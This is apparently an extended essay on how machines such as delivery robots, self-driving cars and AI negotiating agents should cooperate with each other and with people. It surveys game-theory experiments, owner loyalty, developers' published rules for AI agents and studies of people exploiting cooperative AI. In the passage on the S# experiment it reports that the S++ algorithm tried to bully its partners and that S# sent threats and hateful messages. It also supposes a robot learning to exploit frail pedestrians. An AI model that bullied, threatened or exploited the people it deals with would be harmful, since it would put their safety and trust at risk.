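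The equality agent was the only moral agent to do as well as the selfish one when the two played the Prisoner's Dilemma, with both defecting in every run. It earns a reward of 1 when payoffs are equal and 0.4 when they are unequal, so it does best by matching its opponent. But mutual cooperation earns it no more than mutual defection, and two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half the runs. An equality agent also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. Longer training slowly led it to cooperate, so incomplete learning was part of the problem.

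The experiment shows that a reward can make agents cooperate perfectly with each other and still leave them defenceless against a selfish agent. A firm that tested its robots only with copies of themselves would not notice the problem. These agents are very simple, as Tennant and colleagues acknowledge, and a delivery robot would have more information than the previous pair of moves. The experiment also did not include an agent trained to punish defectors, and they leave that question open.

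Other researchers start from character rather than the reward for a single move. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) proposes a framework for artificial moral cognition based on virtue ethics. This approach suits the problem in one respect, because many people would expect a virtuous agent to know when kindness has become gullibility. But Tennant and colleagues' mixed agent combined two virtues, and others exploited it as easily as the agent that was only kind. Adding virtues helps only if the designer specifies which should take priority when they conflict.

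### Telling faults from malice

Tit for tat responds to a fault as it would to an attack. Suppose two robots that play tit for tat have been cooperating, and a software error makes one of them defect. The other retaliates at the next meeting, while the first goes back to cooperating. The first then retaliates at the meeting after that, and they keep alternating in this way until another error occurs. Each averages 2.5 points per meeting instead of 3, although neither was programmed to defect first.

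In simulations of evolving populations, cooperation emerges more readily when agents can recognise each other's intentions, make commitments and apologise. Each ability helps both on its own and in combination with the others. These results suggest that a cooperative machine might also need such abilities.

Recognising intentions would let a robot tell whether a competitor has broken down or is blocking it on purpose. Firms can also change the payoffs by making a commitment. Suppose two firms agree that if only one of their robots defects, its firm will pay the other *k* in compensation. In the pavement game, defecting against a cooperator then brings 5 − *k* instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector brings *k* instead of 0. If *k* is more than 2, each robot does better by cooperating whatever the other does. The firms need a way to enforce the payment, but they do not have to trust each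 other's motives.

An apology could end the cycle of retaliation by marking a defection as an error, but it has to cost something. If saying "sorry" were enough to restore cooperation, an exploiter could defect and apologise at every meeting. Requiring a payment of more than 2 with each apology would prevent this by removing the gain from defecting. A firm whose robot had defected because of a malfunction would still have reason to pay if it expected enough future meetings.

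### Whether a duty to cooperate includes a duty to bear losses

Loke does not say how much loss a machine should accept to cooperate. His phrase "cooperate when you can and where appropriate" leaves open whether cooperating with an exploiter is ever appropriate.

A duty to cooperate has to include accepting some losses, because a machine cannot begin to cooperate with a stranger without risking being let down. Tit for tat is a reasonable guide to how much to risk. In the pavement game, it risks 1 for the chance of gaining 2 at every later meeting. The case for taking the risk is weaker when the stakes are higher or another meeting is unlikely. A robot might reasonably wait a few seconds for a stranger to pass but refuse to lend a stranger its battery.

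A duty to keep cooperating with a known exploiter is much harder to defend. The Kantian argument does not require it, since everyone could follow the rule "cooperate with those who cooperate", and if they all did, everyone would cooperate. The argument from the function of morality doesn't require it either, because the exploited party has no reason to take part. Philipps describes unconditional cooperation as perhaps saintly, which seems right, since people may admire it but do not usually blame others for falling short of it.

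So refusing to cooperate with exploiters is at least permissible, and Danielson's argument about foxes and rabbits suggests that it might even be a duty. In the example city where half the robots cooperated unconditionally, defectors earned more than conditional cooperators. A firm that lets others exploit its robots therefore harms other firms as well as itself, because it makes defecting profitable and the defectors go on to exploit those firms too. There is some evidence that people already think this way. Danielson's encyclopedia entry, *Artificial Morality*, reports experiments in which most subjects carried out threats to punish unfair behaviour even when this was irrational for them.

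The strength of this duty depends on how much influence a firm has. A small shop with one trusting robot has little effect on whether others gain by defecting, and it would be harsh to blame the shop for being exploited. A firm with 2,000 robots has more effect, and could reasonably be expected not to reward exploitation.

Even then, the duty would be to stop rewarding exploiters, and retaliation is only one way to do that. A robot should still give way to a bully if refusing would block the pavement, because the people trying to get past have done nothing wrong. It should still warn a rival's robot about an open manhole if somebody might otherwise get hurt. Its owner can withhold help that matters only to the exploiter, such as assistance with a flat battery or access to a shared map, and restore it once the other firm's robots start to give way.

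## Cooperation, core functions and the owner's interests

The owner of a delivery robot can object that they bought it to deliver parcels, even if every other machine on the pavement cooperates. How strong this objection is depends on how cooperation relates to the robot's *core function*, the job it was built or bought to do. Cooperation can be a means to that job, a limit on how the robot does it, an extra task beyond it, or a hindrance to it. Loke gives examples of all four but does not distinguish them.

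### Four relations between cooperation and a machine's job

Sharing the locations of free parking spaces helps cars do their job, because they can all park sooner, as their owners want. But each report benefits other cars, not the one that sends it. Suppose finding a space takes 10 minutes alone and 4 minutes when other cars report the spaces they pass. A car that reads the reports but sends none also needs only 4 minutes, and the owner of a car that is still circling would rather it didn't report a nearby space.

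When delivery robots form a single file on a narrow walkway, cooperation limits how they do their job. Each robot still delivers its parcel, but it may not overtake to get there sooner. Owners routinely accept limits of this kind. A firm that hires a van driver can't complain that the driver stops at red lights, because it can only expect delivery within the rules that apply to every van.

Helping a broken-down robot is an extra task for a delivery robot, since it isn't part of delivering parcels. Contributing sensor data can also be an extra task, depending on the data. Besides the cherry blossoms, Loke mentions maps of crowds, traffic, temperature and mobile network strength. A delivery robot can use a map of crowds to plan its route, so adding to one is much like reporting parking spaces, but it has no use for a map of cherry blossoms. Loke is inconsistent about whether his requirement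 includes extra tasks. He asks whether anyone could certify a robot as cooperative "at least within the scope of its core functions", yet he expects a certified robot to rescue others.

A longer journey hinders the job. Loke accepts that single file may increase a robot's travel time "to an extent", without saying how much. How much cooperation hinders the job does not depend on which of the other relations holds. Uploading a temperature reading is an extra task that barely affects a robot's job, while a limit can hinder the job a lot. Suppose a delivery takes 20 minutes and waiting at narrow places adds 10. The robot then makes two deliveries an hour instead of three, and its owner needs 50% more robots to deliver as many parcels. If the owner can afford them, the rule puts more robots on the pavement, even though it was meant to relieve crowding.

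Some machines are made to compete. Loke imagines two advertising robots that compete for a passer-by's attention. Neither owner wants their robot to tell the other robot which people are likely to stop and listen. Limits still make sense, because neither robot should block the path or drown the other out. So cooperation can apply as a limit to nearly any machine in a public space, but as a means only when the owners' aims are compatible.

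### Two roads into the city

Cooperation can benefit owners as a group even if some of them gain nothing on a given day. Suppose 1,000 cars drive into a city each morning by one of two roads. The old road always takes 60 minutes. The bypass takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of cars that use it, so it takes 6 minutes with 100 cars and 60 minutes with all 1,000.

If each car serves only its owner, every car takes the bypass, because the bypass is faster as long as anyone else stays off it. All of them then need 60 minutes, and the city might as well not have built the bypass. If a share *x* of the cars takes the bypass instead, the average journey in minutes is

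60*x*² + 60(1 − *x*).

This is lowest when *x* is one half. The 500 cars on the bypass then take 30 minutes, the 500 on the old road take 60, and the average is 45.

Loke reports that cars which coordinate their routes at junctions could all arrive earlier. In this example that cannot happen on any single day, since a car on the old road needs 60 minutes however well the others cooperate. Its owner is no worse off than when everyone crowded onto the bypass, but could save almost 30 minutes by switching. Each car that switches slows everyone on the bypass by 3.6 seconds:

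| Cars already on the bypass | Time the switching car saves | Total time the others lose |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 700 | 18 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 900 | 6 minutes | 54 minutes |

The first car to switch roads gains as much time as the other cars lose combined, and each of them loses too little to notice. Because the total hardly changes, a designer can't justify the rule by the harm one selfish car does. The Kantian objection to making an exception of oneself is a more convincing justification, since the switching car gains only because the other cars on the old road stay there.

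Some cars have to take the old road, and a fixed assignment would give the same 500 owners the benefit of the bypass every day. Under the K-question, "take the bypass" and "take the old road" both lead to 60-minute journeys if every car does the same. The machine needs a rule such as "take the bypass every other day", with half the cars starting on each road. Each owner then averages 45 minutes. Tossing a coin each day works almost as well and requires no communication. The number of cars on the bypass would usually be within about 30 of 500, which changes the journey by less than two minutes. But each owner would get the old road on all five days of a working week about once in 32 weeks.

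Taking turns treats all journeys as equally important, though some matter more than others. Suppose half the owners would pay 30 cents to save a minute and the other half would pay 10 cents. Taking turns saves each owner an average of 15 minutes a day, worth $4.50 to the first group and $1.50 to the second. If the first group always takes the bypass and pays the second group $4 each per day, each owner in the first group gains $5 a day and each in the second gains $4, so everybody prefers payment to turns. But what people would pay to save a minute depends on their wealth as well as the urgency of their journey, so a nurse who is late for a shift might lose the bypass to a banker on his way to play golf.

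Some owners may also refuse to take part. Suppose only 400 cars cooperate, and the other 600 always take the bypass. If the 400 take turns, 200 of them use the old road each day and the bypass takes 48 minutes, so cooperative cars average 54 minutes and selfish ones 48. The city's total travel time would be lowest if all 400 took the old road every day. The average for all cars would then fall from about 50 minutes to 46, but cooperative cars would need 60 minutes and selfish ones 36.

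An owner can fairly refuse to use the old road every day for the sake of 600 owners who never use it. Owners can also expect the manufacturer to tell them that their cars take turns, and to allow exceptions for emergencies. Such exceptions add little to other owners' travel time. If 100 cars a day have a real emergency, 400 of the other 900 can still use the bypass, and the 900 average just under 47 minutes. But nobody can reasonably demand a car that always takes the bypass, because if every owner had one, every trip would take 60 minutes.

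### Whether cooperation needs a moral agent

All 1,000 cars can crowd onto the bypass without anyone getting hurt, which bears on a dispute about whether machines need moral reasoning to do their jobs or only good safety engineering. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that robots seem to gain no "critical or unique operational function" from ethical reasoning. They are criticizing the case for making *artificial moral agents*, machines that take moral considerations into account in choosing what to do.

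They distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt a frail resident, so its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works where lives are at stake, yet a human operator decides what to do. A robot with no moral role is no more novel than a coffee machine in a hospital. If a robot does have a moral role, people chose to give it one and did not have to.

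Van Wynsberghe and Robbins treat harm as a matter of safety. A lawnmower has a guard over its blades, a lift door has a sensor, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. If a robot is so complex that its makers cannot predict its behaviour, they can restrict where it works. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz argued that a robot needs moral competence because any everyday decision can become morally charged if someone might be harmed. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that his argument would also apply to a fridge or a kettle, if leaking personal data counts as harm. They want a moratorium on selling robots said to have ethical reasoning skills.

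Eight machine ethicists and commentators, who often disagree with each other, replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). Fabio Fossa argues that the task determines whether a machine has a moral role. If a task requires moral agency when a person does it, as driving arguably does, a machine that fully takes over the task also takes over the moral role. On this view, Corti lacks a moral role only because a person finishes its task. Fossa also distinguishes moral constraints from safety constraints, so a car with no moral sensitivity might still be safe. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson add that ethics means taking the best available action, even if it causes some harm. A robot looking after a child might rightly push him over to stop him running in front of a car.

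Others in the same collection concede a good deal. Alejandro Rosas thinks present robots need only implicit rules of the form "if the facts are *p*, do *x*", which their programmers derive from ethical principles that the robots never use. Alan Winfield agrees that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable, and calls the moratorium premature because nobody had started to develop such agents commercially. Adam Poulsen would put safety first and add ethical choices within the limits it sets. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls but takes them back if the user is about to hit something.

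Part of the dispute is about words. Poulsen says that a robot that is safe by design already counts as an implicit ethical agent, whereas van Wynsberghe and Robbins use moral terms only for machines that reason about morality. Both sides could approve of the same delivery robot but disagree about whether to call it an ethical agent.

The two-road example suggests that each side is partly right. Safety engineering alone would not produce the even split, since a car that aims to travel safely and quickly takes the bypass. Someone has to decide that other people's time matters. As Fossa's distinction implies, this is a moral decision, but the car does not have to make it. A program can alternate between roads using a calendar, without any moral concepts. Single file also fits the form that Rosas describes: if the walkway is too narrow for two robots and another is ahead, fall in behind it.

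Rescues are harder to reduce to a rule. Whether a robot should stop for a stranded competitor depends on many facts, such as whether the competitor is on a tram line or beside a wall, and whether the helper is carrying a pizza or insulin. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that the robot should call a human operator, much as Corti does. That works while rescues are rare. Fossa objects that a machine that freezes at every moral question would lose much of its appeal, and Erica Neely, another contributor, thinks general-purpose machines would meet too many kinds of situation for a person to step in each time. Their point seems stronger for AI systems that run many kinds of errands than for food-delivery robots.

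### Loyalty to the owner

Machines can follow a rule to cooperate without being moral agents, but the rule can still conflict with their obligations to the people they serve. Loke concedes that stakeholders' requirements can contradict the cooperative action, which makes "cooperate first" problematic, but he does not say whether cooperation or those requirements should take priority. For example, a firm might promise delivery within 15 minutes and program its robots to overtake whenever staying in single file would make them late.

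The main argument for undivided loyalty is that people who delegate a task usually can't check how it was done. An owner whose car takes 60 minutes cannot easily tell whether the bypass was full or the car gave up its place. A client would stop confiding in a lawyer they suspected of conceding whenever the other side stood to gain more. Owners might likewise switch off a cooperative setting, or buy a different car, if they could never be sure whose interests the car was serving.

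Yet loyalty has limits among people too. A lawyer has to argue for the client but may not lie to the court, and a courier has to hurry but may not knock people over. Clients don't see these limits as betrayal, because they know about them in advance and the other side's lawyers must follow them too. Single file can work the same way. If a city requires it of every firm, no customer can get faster service from a less considerate competitor, and the firm should not have promised to deliver in 15 minutes. If only one firm adopts it, its customers wait longer while competitors' robots overtake. The firm then has a good reason to ask for a common rule, but its robots still should not push past people.

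Extra tasks generally need the owner's agreement, because they use the owner's time, battery and information for somebody else's purposes. Other people's agreement may matter too. A delivery robot's camera can record where customers live, and a firm that contributes the footage to a city map gives away information that belongs partly to those customers. An easy rescue that prevents serious harm doesn't need the owner's agreement. If a robot can push another robot off a tram line in a few seconds, its owner has no more right to object than an employer whose courier stops to pull someone out of the road.

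Owners also need protection from manufacturers. A manufacturer that writes the routing rule decides whose trips take longer, for thousands of people, and it could reserve the bypass for owners who pay for a premium subscription. The other cars would behave as if they were cooperating, but the manufacturer would be selling the time their owners gave up. A duty of loyalty to the owner would give those owners grounds to complain, which a goal of reducing total travel time would not.

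A machine can also fail its user by enforcing a sensible rule too rigidly. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking with her partner and tries to escape by car when he becomes violent. The car detects alcohol on her breath and will not start. A routing rule with no exceptions could similarly fail someone on the way to hospital. The car might be unable to verify the emergency, so a better design would let the owner claim one and have a person investigate false claims afterwards.

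### Developers' rules for dealing with other people's AI agents

These questions also arise for AI systems that act for people in conversation, such as an assistant that negotiates a delivery slot with another firm's assistant. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The document addresses this case directly. It defines *principals* as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts: Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and users. An AI agent that negotiates for someone else is not a principal.

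Claude should be courteous to such an agent if the agent is courteous too, but does not have to follow its instructions. If the agent turns out to be adversarial or ill-intentioned, Claude can treat it with suspicion. This resembles tit for tat, although it concerns manners and trust more than payoffs. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the people on the other side "without representing their interests in the negotiation". It also wants Claude to keep the same core values with AI systems as with humans, so Claude should presumably also be honest with the agent that negotiates for them.

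The same rules apply when the other agent is another copy of Claude. Danielson's conditional cooperators cooperated with their own copies, but two copies of Claude that work for different people are supposed to stay on opposite sides. This protects users, who would have little reason to trust a negotiator that favoured copies of itself. A shared design would therefore not by itself lead two agents to split the bypass.

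OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the revision, describes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. An agent that works for somebody else is none of these, so it seems to have no authority to give instructions. The same document commits OpenAI to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, which promises the user loyalty even against the manufacturer.

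OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the revised text organises the rules around five values. The most important is faithfulness to human intent, which, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), does not mean following instructions to the letter. Another is care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as considering the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Those affected would include the person another agent represents.

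Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes two examples from the revised Spec that show how a model can be loyal to its user within limits. In one, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means. The model learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. It may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. In the other, the model writes to the user's colleagues to change the restaurant for a meal. It knows from an earlier conversation that the user is pregnant, but mentions only dietary restrictions. A robot that shares sensor data could likewise report that a pavement is blocked without revealing whose door it was heading for.

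One change in the revision might loosen the limits on loyalty. Infobae reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a "user-level" principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation. If this means that a user can authorise side effects the model would otherwise avoid, it makes sense for effects on the user's own files or money, but less sense for effects on strangers, such as other drivers when a car joins a crowded road, because the user cannot consent for them. Limits on what the user can authorise would then have to come from the Spec's values of care and harm minimisation.

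The two companies' rules lead to similar conduct in easy cases. Under either set of rules, an agent that wants the bypass for its user may not falsely claim an emergency, and it does not have to obey another agent that tells it to use the old road. OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution.

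The harder cases involve no dishonesty. If 1,000 truthful and courteous agents each ask for the bypass, all their users still need 60 minutes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The invented bereavement probably has an overdetermined answer, since nearly every moral view condemns it.

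In a harder case, two agents want the same loading bay at nine o'clock. One user could wait until ten with little inconvenience, while the other has a refrigerated lorry that is about to fail. Neither company requires the first user's agent to argue for giving the lorry the slot, but both ask it to consider the people affected. The agent could tell its user about the lorry and ask whether ten would do, which leaves the decision with the person who would be inconvenienced.

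## What it means for machines to live alongside people

Loke writes that machines should learn to "live" with each other, as humans live together, and not only with humans. He puts "live" in quotation marks without defining it, and he more or less takes living with people for granted, although it may be the harder of the two. A user whose agent asks whether ten o'clock would suit them can say no, but pedestrians who meet a delivery robot have no agent, and in most cities nobody asked them whether they wanted to share the pavement with it.

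### Grades of sharing a space

Researchers who study how people and robots interact usually distinguish coexistence, cooperation and collaboration. Most of their examples come from factories and warehouses. In *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024), robots that carry goods around a warehouse while people pack them illustrate coexistence. A person and a robot that handle the same object one after the other on a production line cooperate, and they collaborate if they carry it together. *A Collaborative Robot-Assisted Manufacturing Assembly Process* (2024) and *Human-machine Symbiosis* (2021) use the same three words but draw the lines elsewhere:

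| | Coexistence | Cooperation | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* | Same environment, no mutual interference | Shared workspace and set roles, but never the same item at once | Active joint work towards a shared goal |
| *A Collaborative Robot-Assisted Manufacturing Assembly Process* | Same physical space, separate workspaces | Shared workspace, tasks in sequence | Same task at the same time, often with contact |
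| *Human-machine Symbiosis* | Same place and time | A common goal as well | A higher form of cooperation |

The main disagreement is about when a shared aim is required. *Human-machine Symbiosis* and Loke's dictionary definition both require one for cooperation. *Human-machine Symbiosis* also warns that authors in the field use terms like "cooperation" imprecisely and inconsistently.

None of the three grades fits a pavement well. A factory robot that merely coexists with people has its own workspace and must stop when somebody enters it. A delivery robot has no workspace of its own, and if it stopped whenever a person came near, it would hardly move on a busy street. The grades also have no separate category for coordination between parties with different aims, probably because a factory has a manager who assigns the tasks. On a pavement, the robot and the pedestrian have to work out between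 themselves who goes where.

Loke's word "live" therefore seems to require different behaviour towards machines and towards people. He wants machines to cooperate by warning each other of hazards and rescuing each other. With pedestrians, a robot mostly needs to coexist and coordinate, as a considerate neighbour does. A woman walking to work shares no aim with a robot carrying noodles, and she shouldn't need to share one to get past it.

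### The Fukuoka declaration and the coexistence society

People in robotics talked about robots coexisting with humans well before delivery robots became common. The World Robot Declaration, issued at a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, in February 2004, set out three expectations for next-generation robots. They would coexist with human beings as partners, assist people physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society.

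The declaration mixes the grades. A partner that assists someone psychologically does far more than coexist, and its user has presumably agreed to the arrangement. The declaration suits a robot that helps an elderly man out of bed better than one that passes his front door on its way to someone else's. It also lists expectations only of robots, with nothing that people should do for them.

In *Toward the Human–Robot Co-Existence Society* (2009), Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun examined what the law would need to do if robots lived alongside people. They reported that officials, especially in Japan and South Korea, expected this society to emerge by 2030. Industrial robots work in isolated settings under strict rules, but the new robots would move among people in places not arranged for them. Designers cannot foresee every situation in which such a robot might hurt someone,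 a danger that Weng, Chen and Sun called *open-texture risk*. They proposed a legal framework built around "safety intelligence", and doubted that rules modelled on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics could keep people safe.

They treat coexistence mainly as preventing injury, but Loke wants more than that. Pedestrians have since found that a robot can be safe and still be a nuisance.

### Robots on pavements

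Loke expects delivery robots to compete for walkway space with people and with each other. He notes that in December 2017 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors limited each firm to three robots and the whole city to nine. The robots could operate only in industrial areas with few pedestrians, and a human operator had to stay nearby. Loke adds that firms seemed to have more freedom by the time he was writing.

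He also mentions a security robot that people bullied and forced off the street. The San Francisco SPCA, an animal charity, hired the robot in 2017 to patrol the pavements around its building. Critics complained that it was there to drive away homeless people. Some people knocked it over, covered it with a tarpaulin and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. The charity withdrew the robot after the city threatened to fine it for operating without a permit.

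Loke concludes from such cases that robots need better coordination. That would help with crowding, but it would not have saved the security robot, because its critics objected to its job and would have objected just as much if it had made way for everyone.

The most serious conflicts have involved disabled people. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road in Pittsburgh when she found a Starship delivery robot waiting on the dropped kerb she needed to reach the pavement. She was stuck in the road as the lights changed. In September 2025 a widely shared video from West Hollywood showed a Serve robot cutting in front of a man on a mobility scooter and stopping, after which the two collided. Cities have responded differently. Toronto's council banned robots from its pavements in December 2021, after its accessibility committee warned that they were a hazard to people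 with limited mobility or vision. Chicago let Serve and Coco operate.

In both of these incidents the robot had stopped, which is the standard safe response in a factory. But a stopped robot can still block someone's way. If a pavement is 1.5 metres wide, a robot 60 centimetres wide and a wheelchair 70 centimetres wide can pass with 20 centimetres to spare. If a tree narrows the pavement to 1.2 metres, they can't pass at all. Someone on foot could step into the road, but the wheelchair user might have to go back 100 metres to the last dropped kerb. The robot has to reverse, so its designers have to make sure it can detect when this happens and has somewhere to reverse to.

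### Who should yield

When a robot and a person are in each other's way, the robot should nearly always yield, whether or not robots matter morally. If it backs up, the firm that owns it loses a few seconds, while a detour can exhaust someone who has trouble walking. If they collide, the person is the one who gets hurt. The firm also chose to put the robot there for profit.

The rule that robots should yield to people has exceptions. A robot should not reverse into a cyclist to make way for a walker, and a robot that has broken down cannot yield. If a bored teenager keeps blocking a robot for half an hour, its operator may reasonably ask him to stop. But if a street is so busy that a robot that always yields could never complete its deliveries, it is sensible to conclude that the street is unsuitable for robots at that hour. San Francisco followed roughly this logic when it restricted robots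 to quiet areas.

It is harder to say whether pedestrians owe the machines anything in return. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who benefit from others' restraint in a joint scheme owe them similar restraint. Robert Nozick objected that nobody can put people under an obligation by giving them benefits they did not ask for. Nozick's objection seems right for most pedestrians. A passer-by gets nothing from somebody else's delivery. A robot that makes way for her only gives back space she would have had if the firm had kept it off the pavement, so she does not owe it anything for doing so.

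A pedestrian still has duties to the people who own and rely on a delivery robot. She shouldn't smash it, because it belongs to someone, as a parked bicycle does, and she shouldn't trap it for fun while a customer waits for medicine. These duties require her to leave the robot alone, but not to step aside for it. A customer who orders by robot every evening perhaps owes it a little more patience, since he accepts the benefits of robot delivery.

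### An algorithm that learned to cooperate with people

People might cooperate with machines without owing them anything. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) looked for an algorithm that could build lasting cooperation with people in repeated games. They compared 25 existing algorithms and tested the most consistent performer, S++, with people. S++ cooperated well with copies of itself, but in four games with people, the two players cooperated with each other in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people often failed to cooperate too.

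The researchers then let players exchange *cheap talk*, messages that cost nothing and bind nobody, and gave S++ the ability to send and use them. The resulting algorithm, called S#, works in four steps:

1. It computes a set of strategies from the rules of the game. Each offers the partner some division of the gains, and some also punish a partner who deviates.
2. It discards strategies that could not earn its current target payoff.
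3. If the partner has proposed a plan, it prefers strategies that fit the plan.
4. It follows one strategy for several rounds, then moves its target towards what it actually earned. For example, if the old target gets a weight of 0.9, a target of 3 and recent earnings of 1 produce a new target of 2.8.

The punishments remove the gain from defecting. With the pavement payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Crandall and colleagues also used, a partner who defects once gets 5 instead of 3. If both then defect, the partner gets 1 per round instead of 3. After one round of punishment, the partner has a total of 6, the same as from cooperating throughout. After two, the partner has 7 instead of 9, and S# sends a message forgiving the partner and offering to cooperate again.

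The researchers ran three studies with 220 participants, who played 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game of Chicken and a third game, against each other and against the algorithm S#. Without messages, neither kind of pair cooperated often. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation for both kinds. Pairs of S# algorithms cooperated even more often, largely because S# usually kept its word and stayed cooperative once cooperation had begun, while many people did neither. S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and people sent more praise.

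This result is impressive, but two features of it matter for robots on the street. First, the computer interface hid the players' identities, and many participants could not tell S# from a person, whereas a delivery robot can't pass for one. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a 2019 experiment found that disclosing a bot's identity undermined its ability to elicit cooperation, although the bot itself behaved cooperatively. Second, S++, on which S# is based, exploits partners who let it. In simulated games of Chicken, it first tried to bully its partner and gave up only if the partner resisted. A robot that learned this way might discover that frail pedestrians step aside, and exploit them.

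### People who exploit cooperative machines

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) wanted to know why people cooperate less with machines. People might expect machines to be selfish, or they might take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate. The researchers told participants whether they faced a person or an AI system.

In the nine experiments, 1,975 participants recruited online played for small sums of money. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same position had. In most experiments, each person played a single game once and predicted what the other player would do. In the Trust game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then split the gains at 70 points each or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The other three games in the table appeared in earlier sections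 with different payoffs.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from other people, and none of the differences in the last two columns is statistically significant. They cooperated less with the AI only in games where a player does better by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating. The Stag Hunt is not such a game, and the small gap there could easily be chance. This also suggests that people were not simply trying to beat the machine, since a player who defects against a cooperator in the Stag Hunt ends up ahead of the partner but worse off than by cooperating.

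In another experiment, the AI took a risk to benefit the participant, with no prospect of gain for itself. The participant could then share the winnings equally or take everything. Only 22% of participants shared with the AI, compared with 43% of those paired with a person. People who exploited the AI also reported less guilt than those who exploited a person.

In the Trust game, a machine that cooperates first by trusting the other player gets 70 points if that player reciprocates and 0 otherwise, while stopping guarantees it 30. Trusting therefore earns more on average only if more than 43% of people reciprocate. If people reciprocated as often as they do with each other, the machine would average about 53 points by trusting. If they reciprocated only 34% of the time, as they did with the AI, it would average about 24, so an owner who cared only about points would program it not to trust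 people.

One could object that participants had no reason to feel guilty, because exploiting a machine harms nobody. Karpus and colleagues partly tested this by telling some participants that the AI earned money for an institution. People still exploited it in the Trust game, although exploitation in Chicken was weaker than before. But taking money from an institution differs from taking it from a courier, and the researchers say that cases where the AI earns money for an identifiable person need further study.

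People can also cooperate with humans and AI agents at similar rates but defect for different reasons. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), people cooperated with humans 52% of the time and with AI agents 49% of the time, a gap that could be due to chance. But those who defected against an AI agent were more likely to be trying to exploit their partner than those who defected against a human.

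### Japan and the United States

The original experiments were done with participants in the United States. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 from the American sample. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with people 41% of the time and with AI 42% of the time. As second players in the Trust game, 66% cooperated with a person and 56% with the AI. In Japan, the machine that trusts first would therefore average about 39 points, more than the 30 it would get by playing safe.

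The researchers write that exploitation of algorithms is absent in Japan, which slightly overstates their evidence. The ten-point gap in the Trust game was not statistically significant, but a sample of this size could miss a modest difference. They have firmer evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. This fits the guilt that people reported after exploiting a cooperative AI, which averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States on a scale from 0 to 6.

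Affection for robots may not be the explanation. Karpus and colleagues cite a survey of 50 studies that suggests people in Japan and Korea view robots less positively than people in Western countries do, despite having more contact with them. Whatever the cause, designers cannot assume that robot behavior that works in Japan will also work in the United States.

### Agents that were fair

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, tested whether a machine's character changes how people treat it. The *machine penalty* is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with each other. The researchers recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round. Before choosing, the two players each sent two messages. The partner was another student or an agent run by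 the language model GPT-4, with one of three personas:

- A *selfish* agent aimed only at its own payoff.
- A *cooperative* agent aimed at the best joint outcome.
- A *fair* agent balanced its own interest against the common one and leaned slightly towards its own.

The prompts never told the agents to cooperate, defect or break a promise. Half the participants knew whether their partner was a human or a machine. They cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people, but less with cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, and with selfish agents, by about one. The pattern was the same among participants who did not know.

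The cooperative agents' failure is the more surprising one, because they always kept their promises and participants rated them more trustworthy and likeable than people. But participants disagreed about whether others would return such an agent's kindness or exploit it. Participants expected others to cooperate with the fair agents, and this expectation was the best predictor of whether they cooperated themselves.

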